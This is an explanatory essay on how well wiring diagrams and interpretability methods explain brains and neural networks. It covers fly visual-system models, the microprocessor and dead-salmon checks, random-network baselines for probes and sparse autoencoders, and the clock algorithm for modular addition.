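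τ × dV/dt = V₀ − V + Σ w × ReLU(V′)

where V₀ is the neuron's resting voltage, τ sets how slowly it responds, and the sum runs over the neurons that send it signals, whose voltages are V′. Light adds a further input to the photoreceptors. The weight of each connection is

w = s × n × α

where s is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, n is the number of synapses and α is the strength of one synapse. The wiring diagram supplied n, and data on gene activity supplied s. The researchers didn't know V₀, τ or α. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same V₀ and τ, and that all connections between the same two types share the same α. This left only 734 unknown numbers.

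The researchers trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. A second network translated the model's activity into an estimate of motion. Because this second network received only the activity at a single moment, it could not detect motion by itself, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect it.

The researchers trained 50 models and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light to increase or decrease for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured this. They also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the true wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted the light preferences correctly but predicted the direction of motion poorly. With training but only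 a coarse diagram of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

The model also gives a compact explanation of why one kind of T4 cell responds to bright edges moving upwards. The cell receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slow inhibition from above. An edge moving upwards reaches the excitatory inputs first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards reaches the inhibitory inputs first, and their delayed signal arrives in time to cancel the excitation. This explanation involves a few cell types and their timing, leaves out most of the 1.5 million connections, and agrees with experiments on real flies.

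However, not every model with this wiring learned this mechanism from the task. In some of the 50 models, T4 cells of this kind preferred downward motion, and in others they had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the correct group, 5.316 for the reversed group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The correct models did best, but their error was less than half a percent below that of the reversed models, which is weak evidence for choosing a mechanism. In the reversed models, two types of cell that inhibit T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark, so measuring the T4 cell's preferred direction in a real fly also determines those two preferences.

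The model leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons respond, and it covers only one of the tasks this part of the brain performs. The wiring was unusually helpful because it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of sparseness on artificial networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They gave new networks the same connections as the originals, but not the same connection strengths, and trained them on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the original and new networks had a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did.

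### A whole fly brain with one free parameter

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons across the whole fly brain without training the model. A signal from one neuron changes the voltage of the next in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers took every setting from earlier work except how much a single synapse changes the voltage, which they had to choose.

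The researchers first activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model. In every simulation, this activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 simulations. They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would activate MN9, and tested the predictions by activating each type with light in living flies. Of the 11 types predicted to activate MN9, 10 made the flies extend the tube, as did 4 of the other 95.

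The model's predictions were 95% accurate, but only 14 of the 106 types had the effect, so always predicting "no" would have been 87% accurate. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is impressive for such a simple simulation.

The model's failures follow from what it leaves out. A type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that in turn inhibits the feeding circuit, so it probably triggers feeding by lifting that inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another type, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding that the model does not reproduce. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron, which suggests that the missing signal is chemical, as it often was in the worm.

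The fly models probably look better than the worm simulation partly because they were tested on easier questions. Their tests had yes-or-no answers within well-studied pathways, such as whether a cell prefers light or dark, or whether a feeding tube moves. Randi and colleagues tested the worm simulation on the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a related difference in a model of the fly larva, where the number and strength of the connections govern the overall response and the exact wiring governs how inputs are routed. A coarse test can therefore miss errors in the exact wiring.

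Researchers can also interpret a wiring diagram without simulating it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone that six cell types help the fly see shapes, a hypothesis for experimenters to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyzed the wiring mathematically and found small groups of neurons that should work nearly independently. It also calls for experiments that disturb the neurons to measure how widely signals actually spread.

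### Why wiring leaves activity open, and how a few recordings help

The same wiring can produce different activity. Suppose a sensory neuron excites neurons A and B equally, A excites neuron C, and B inhibits C. A and B each multiply their input by a gain, a property of the cell that doesn't appear in a wiring diagram. If the sensory neuron's activity is 10 and the gains of A and B are 2 and 1, A reaches 20 and B reaches 10. C then receives 20 − 10 = 10 and fires. If the gains are instead 1 and 2, C receives 10 − 20 = −10 and stays silent.

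A few recordings can remove much of this uncertainty. If C passes on its input unchanged, a researcher who records 20 in A and 10 in C can subtract to find that B is at 10 without recording it. Without the wiring diagram, the researcher wouldn't know whether B inhibits C, excites it or has no connection to it.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this effect. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a brain, and gave a second network, the "student", the same connections but not the gains and other properties of the single neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but failed to do so when it wasn't given the teacher's connections. Two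 of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the circuit behind the adult fly's sense of direction.

The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network, much as in Gao and colleagues' theory of recording. The new result covers particular unrecorded neurons as well as the shape of the population's path. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record next. However, the work was a simulation, and the student had the right kind of equations for modeling its teacher. A real brain also has signals that travel outside the wiring, as in the worm.

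### New maps in 2026

In September 2026, HHMI Janelia, Google and partners released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, covering both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it to the public in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*.

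Researchers at Janelia have also connected nerve-cord wiring to a simulated body. The Chinese-language news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how they linked each of the body's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that of living flies. Activating those simulated neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) simulates behaviour from the wiring without training.

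The new map also inspired popular videos of fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code where it was available and found that most of these demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber program had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly "saw". Connecting real wiring to a trained system does not by itself show that the wiring produces the behavior, so it mattered that Lappalainen and colleagues' second network could not detect motion on its own.

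No one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. The largest relevant dataset covers part of the visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes how researchers have used the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons from this dataset to set up artificial networks, which did better on decision tasks than networks without such constraints. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) takes this approach and shows that cortical wiring is a useful starting point for training, but it does not explain what the mouse's cortex does with that wiring.

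### Access to brains and to artificial networks

Even in the worm and the fly, researchers have much less access to the nervous system than to an artificial network. Most of the differences make the artificial network easier to explain, but some make it harder.

| Point of comparison | Worm or fly | Artificial network | Which is easier to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share observed | Nearly all of the worm's head neurons, pooled over many animals | Every weight and activation in one network | The artificial network |
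| Interventions | Light activates a chosen neuron, but by varying amounts | A researcher can set any activation to any value | The artificial network, with a risk of unnatural states |
| Repeatability | The same stimulus can produce responses of different size, or even opposite sign | The same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding | The artificial network |
| Noise | Always present | Absent unless engineers add it | Mixed |
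| Chemical signals | Some bypass the wiring | None | The artificial network |
| Recurrence | Signals travel round loops | A typical language model runs through its layers once per token | The artificial network, but brain explanations transfer less well |
| Cell types | Many, and researchers can target them genetically | Few kinds of unit, without labels | The brain |
| Copies | Similar neurons in every animal, but no identical animals | Exact copies, but no matching neurons in separately trained networks | Mixed |
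| Training history | Evolution and a lifetime of experience, mostly unrecorded | Engineers can save each stage and train again | The artificial network |

Exact interventions can push an artificial network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. A brain's mechanisms have to work despite noise, which helps neuroscientists because very small differences in activity are then unlikely to matter much. In a network without noise, researchers cannot safely ignore a tiny difference, because it might carry information.

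The line attractor in the monkey study depends on recurrence, which is absent from a single pass through a typical language model, although the model does take the tokens it has already generated as input. The lack of recurrence within a pass makes it easier for researchers to trace a signal from layer to layer, but it also means they cannot assume they will find the same mechanisms.

*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) treats the brain's variety of cells as a major difference from AI. In the fly, this variety made modeling much easier, because sorting neurons into types reduced what would have been more than a million unknowns to 734. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed cells, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model with random settings. Artificial neurons don't come labeled by type,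 so researchers have to discover any useful grouping.

Copies of a network matter because an explanation should ideally apply to more than one network. Randi and colleagues could pool data from 113 worms because each neuron has a counterpart in every worm. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the solutions of 3,400 artificial networks trained on four tasks. As tasks became more complex, the networks' activity became more alike while their weights became less alike. For such networks, an explanation of the joint activity is more likely to apply to another network than a list of weights is.

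The most important difference is that a connectome shows which neurons connect and roughly how strongly, whereas an artificial network's weights and design completely determine its activity. So the mismatch between the worm's wiring diagram and its activity is no reason to think that an artificial network's weights leave something out.

### Models that predict the brain without explaining it

As Thompson noted, researchers can know exactly what an artificial network computes and still not understand it. Neuroscientists now face a similar problem with foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on large amounts of brain data. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans of people watching, listening and reading. It draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. In *Building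 AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, trained on activity recorded while mice watched action films.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models that predict brain activity will improve with more data. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether these models will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

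These models may have too many parameters to yield simple ideas. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts them with Newton's laws, which you can use to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. Thompson's reply to the demand for compact theories also applies here, since the true account of a brain may not be simple.

A model that predicts well for the wrong reasons is a bigger problem. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) reports an experiment at York University in Canada that reversed the usual test. Artificial networks predicted the responses of real visual neurons to pictures fairly well, but the real neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' internal responses. Comparisons between different brains did not show this imbalance. The networks therefore seem to contain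 processing that the brain does not use. Recording too few neurons can't be the whole explanation, because that limit also applies to comparisons between brains. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, takes agreement between networks and the visual cortex as the default and asks where it fails.

Intervention can distinguish models that make equally good predictions. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict activity in the visual cortex equally well. The models performed differently when researchers used each one to design images that should make a monkey's neurons fire at chosen levels. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University discusses the related strategy of provoking disagreement between rival models in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why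 are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

Supporters can answer that researchers can experiment on a predictive model, much as they do on a laboratory animal. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* acknowledges that a high prediction score rarely explains why a model resembles the brain. It describes a method for locating and disturbing the relevant parts of a language model, developed to find out why models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex when people hear speech. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), two researchers expect foundation models to transform the field but say that scientists first need to understand the models' mechanisms better, which would make interpretability part of neuroscience.

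David Sussillo, who helped develop the fixed-point method used in the monkey study, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him in The Transmitter, suggests that AI will probably help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still teach AI something in the long term. How much AI models explain about the brain will depend partly on whether their parts match parts of a brain. They don't in a foundation model trained only on recordings, but they do in the fly vision model, so researchers could trace a correct prediction to slow inhibition of a T4 cell and check it in a living fly.

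## Two checks on the methods: a microprocessor and a dead salmon

Neuroscientists rarely know the right explanation of the brain they are studying, so they can't easily tell how close a method has brought them to it. But they can test the method on a system that people already understand completely. They can also test it on a system with nothing to explain and see whether it still produces an explanation.

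### A chip with a known explanation

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had stripped the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and produced a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors. A transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal turn another on or off. A simulation built from the wiring diagram can run real games, and it let Jonas and Kording record the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any part.

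Engineers explain the chip in layers. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small storage locations inside the chip). The unit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says the chip is attractive because "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

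The games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall stood in for an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, and each "behaviour" was the first ten seconds after the game started.

### What the standard analyses found

Jonas and Kording first damaged the chip one transistor at a time, fixing each in the "on" position and checking whether the console still drew the first frame of each game. The damage stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, only one game for 186, and none for the rest. An engineer would say that these transistors do small general jobs that any program can use. If one of them handles the carry into the highest digit of a sum, for example, damaging it will stop only the games that add large numbers while they start up. The result would be accurate, but it would mostly reflect which numbers the games add. A neuroscientist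 with similar results from a brain might instead conclude that some cells are specific to Donkey Kong.

They then plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of the stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If the game runs different code when the screen is dark than when it is bright, for instance, every transistor that the code uses will seem tuned to dark or bright.

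To analyse the wiring, they used an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. In the part of the chip around the registers, it separated transistors that store values from those that invert signals and those that control access to the registers. An engineer would recognise these groups, but the transistors are all of one physical type, and the groups don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

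Jonas and Kording also estimated connections from activity alone, using Granger causality. In this method, signal A "causes" signal B if the pasts of A and B together predict B better than B's past alone. They applied it to the average activity of five regions and correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. But during Pitfall they found no influence in the opposite direction, although the accumulator does affect the registers. During Donkey Kong they also wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

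The analysis closest to the monkey study was dimensionality reduction. Jonas and Kording described the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns, and compared the strength of each pattern over time with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the patterns tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real variables that the population of transistors encodes. But the clock ticks during every instruction, so a researcher who found these patterns would still not know how the chip adds two numbers.

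Much of the data from the chip looked like data from a brain. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated even though the whole population was strongly coordinated, and different regions had different rhythms. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, so finding similar patterns in a brain does not by itself show that they matter to how the brain works.

### Objections to the chip experiment

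Jonas and Kording accept that the 6502 differs from a brain in important ways. A small team designed it over a few years, while brains evolved. Neurons are also noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and often have others nearby that can take over their work. Jonas and Kording therefore advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has few parts, no noise and only one type of transistor. This argument is good for most of the analyses but weaker for the lesions, because damage to a single transistor often stops everything, whereas few neuroscientists would expect the loss of one neuron to do so in a mammal.

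Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different difficulty. Engineers can describe the chip module by module because they know what its modules are, but no one knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules is the right way to describe it. If it isn't, methods for studying the brain shouldn't be judged by whether they recover the kind of layered account they failed to recover for the chip.

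The games are also an awkward choice of behaviour because they use many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple task requires attention and several kinds of processing. That reply is reasonable for studies of natural behaviour but less reasonable for the monkey experiment, in which the researchers varied motion, colour and context independently. Mante and colleagues also proposed a mechanism and examined it in a trained network, whereas Jonas and Kording tested the analyses without a theory to guide them. They say a theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

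### Networks built around a known algorithm

For methods designed to explain artificial networks, a network with a known algorithm is a fairer test than a chip. Researchers can build one by writing a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into weights. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so researchers built a collection called InterpBench by retraining such networks to have more natural weights while keeping each component's job the same. In its review of related work, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes circuits known by construction as the clearest source of right answers for testing methods that locate circuits.

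Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test AI agents. One network gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for the input c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Each agent received examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the components that mattered, but not the program. For each component, it had to make observations, propose a role and test the proposal by intervening. It then sorted the components into five types of role and described the whole network's task.

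The researchers also tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. No program specified what each component did, so they worked out the roles through their own interventions.

| Model running the agent | Correct role category, built networks | Correct task, built networks | Correct role description, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
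| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

Gemini was the best at identifying the task in the built networks but by far the worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm conclusion, but the built networks are very simple, averaging about two components each, so success on them may be weak evidence of success on a large trained model.

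Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without requiring a set procedure. It identified the overall task as often as the structured agent running on the same model. But it intervened in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent's correct description of what a network does is therefore poor evidence that the agent has discovered how the network does it.

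Researchers can also plant known features in artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were used far more often than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The planted directions were random, and features in a real model may be easier or harder to find. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the features that produced them.

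### The scan of a dead salmon

Methods can also make the opposite error of finding an effect where there is none, and researchers can check for this by using a system with nothing to find. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes such a check. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen, which changes with brain activity, in small blocks called voxels. In 16 of 8,064 voxels, the signal was significantly higher while the photographs were on display than during rest. Several of these voxels formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

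The threshold for significance was p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response passes about once in a thousand tests. With 8,064 voxels, about 8 should pass by chance. A total of 16 is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to come in clumps.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% risk across the whole scan, each voxel would need p < 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive while allowing for the similarity of neighbouring voxels, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels called significant. No voxel was significant under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

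All the major software packages already included such corrections. When Bennett and colleagues wrote up the scan for the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*, they counted how often researchers used them. They found the corrections in 193 of 260 relevant *NeuroImage* studies from 2008, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had used them.

### Explanations of random networks

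A network with random weights is AI's equivalent of the dead salmon, because it has learned nothing for a method to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, collects cases in which standard methods nonetheless gave plausible explanations of such networks. Maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a classification can still look sensible after researchers randomise the weights. Probes can find information about language in random activations, and sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features. Researchers searching for circuits in small random networks have found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Matching a network to a proposed algorithm is in general no more reliable, because a flexible enough mapping can provably match a network to almost any algorithm.

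Some of these results are false positives like the salmon's, and correcting for the number of tests removes them. Others remain after any such correction because a random network does carry information about its input. Suppose a network codes "good" as (1, 0) and "bad" as (0, 1), and passes the code to two neurons. By chance, the first neuron has weights of 0.9 and 0.2, and the second has weights of 0.4 and 0.7. Their activations are then (0.9, 0.4) for "good" and (0.2, 0.7) for "bad". A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first gets +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "bad". The network has learned nothing about sentiment, but the probe separates the words perfectly because the network gives them different activations.

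Sparse autoencoders may have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained originals. When the researchers gave every token a new random code each time it appeared, the accuracy fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the accuracy depends on each token having a consistent code, and a random network preserves that consistency.

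In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. The problem was that the score did not measure this difference. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in other common tests. Autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to a model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

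### A random-network control for a probe

Méloux and colleagues propose making random networks a routine comparison. For a probe, the test works as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real network's activations and record its accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, train a new probe on the result and record its accuracy. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks whose probes did at least as well as the real one, and call this number k. Then p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

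They applied this to BERT, an early language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random versions of the network. The probe had to tell positive sentences from negative ones. If no random version matched the trained network, p would be 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine matched it, p would be 10/101, or about 0.1, which is too high for the usual standard of 0.05. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have concluded that every layer had learned something about sentiment. But no layer did significantly better than the random versions. The advantage over the random versions grew in the later layers, so BERT may well have learned something about sentiment.

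The test's result depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In another experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the trained code for each token and randomised only the layers that process it. From the codes alone, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and from the output of the last random layer it still accounted for about 38%. It did significantly better on the final layers of the trained model than on the random ones. The trained layers had therefore learned some geography, but much of the geographic information was already in the token codes.

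The test takes little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. But passing it shows only that training made the information easier to read, and the network may still not use that information.

### When several explanations fit

Random networks do not help when more than one explanation fits a trained network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking that the output stays the same. Here the output still equals X with B switched off, which suggests that A produces the output, but the same test with A switched off suggests that B does. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one component.

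The researchers can distinguish between the explanations with a different intervention. If they force A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves only the explanation that uses both. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

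Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. The best explanation would be the one with the lowest average error over those questions. Researchers would report the size of that error, how much the result varies between runs, and all the explanations that tie for best. They could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see which questions they chose.

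Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that the evidence must still single out that algorithm, and this seems right. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest explanations rather than test them.

### From present to used, and from role to organisation

A result can pass all these checks and still be far from identifying a mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues distinguish the claims that researchers tend to conflate.

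A system can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

An intervention can show that a system uses the information, but it may not reveal what a part does. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the same region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect overstates what the region contributes. In language models, the effect of removing a part can understate its contribution. After researchers remove an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.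 To establish a part's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Researchers made no such predictions when they lesioned single transistors in the 6502.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mouse experiment on movement planning. Each side of the brain might have held the plan through its own internal feedback, both sides might have stored it redundantly, or each might have needed the other. The researchers distinguished these possibilities by comparing the effects of silencing one side with those of silencing both.

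Hu and colleagues would then repeat the analysis in other networks, because the researchers may have started with the wrong unit. Studies of language models have found circuits whose algorithm stays much the same as training continues or the model grows, while the components that carry it out change. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can also learn different individual features that together occupy the same larger space.

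## Modular addition: one algorithm in networks with different parts

If different components can run the same algorithm, researchers need a way to tell when two networks do so. Much of the work on this question uses modular addition, a task simple enough that researchers can train thousands of small networks on it and examine their internals.

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks add hours modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

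### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo p = 113, then worked out its algorithm. The network first places each number on a circle. The number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), which rise and fall in waves as a increases. The angle between one number and the next is w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.

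Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, which the network does by multiplying waves:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For addition modulo 7 with k = 1, the angle w is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97, which together are the coordinates of 2, the right answer. No separate step is needed to take the remainder, because nine steps round a circle of seven end in the same place as two steps.

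The network then gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right, since the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. On a single circle, some wrong answers score nearly as well, so the network uses several frequencies and adds the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, two frequencies give:

| Candidate c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
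|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

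### Ablations and the history of training

To check that the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed them and measured the loss, an error score that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they removed these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

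The account of single neurons is less complete. Simple formulas, each built from waves of one frequency, described 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons with their formulas, while leaving the other 79 unchanged, raised the loss by only 3%.

The algorithm also explained a puzzle about training. The network trained on only 30% of the possible sums. It soon memorised these, but got most others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the removal increasingly worsened the network's answers on the memorised sums, although its performance on new sums had not yet improved. The network was therefore already building the wave algorithm before the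 jump. The jump came as weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights during training, cleared away the memorised answers. However, the researchers could identify the frequencies only from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock and reports a different one in very similar networks. The clock has to multiply one input's wave by the other's. Attention heads make this possible because the amount a head copies can depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a version whose heads always copy the same amount, and it learned to add modulo 59 by a method they named the pizza.

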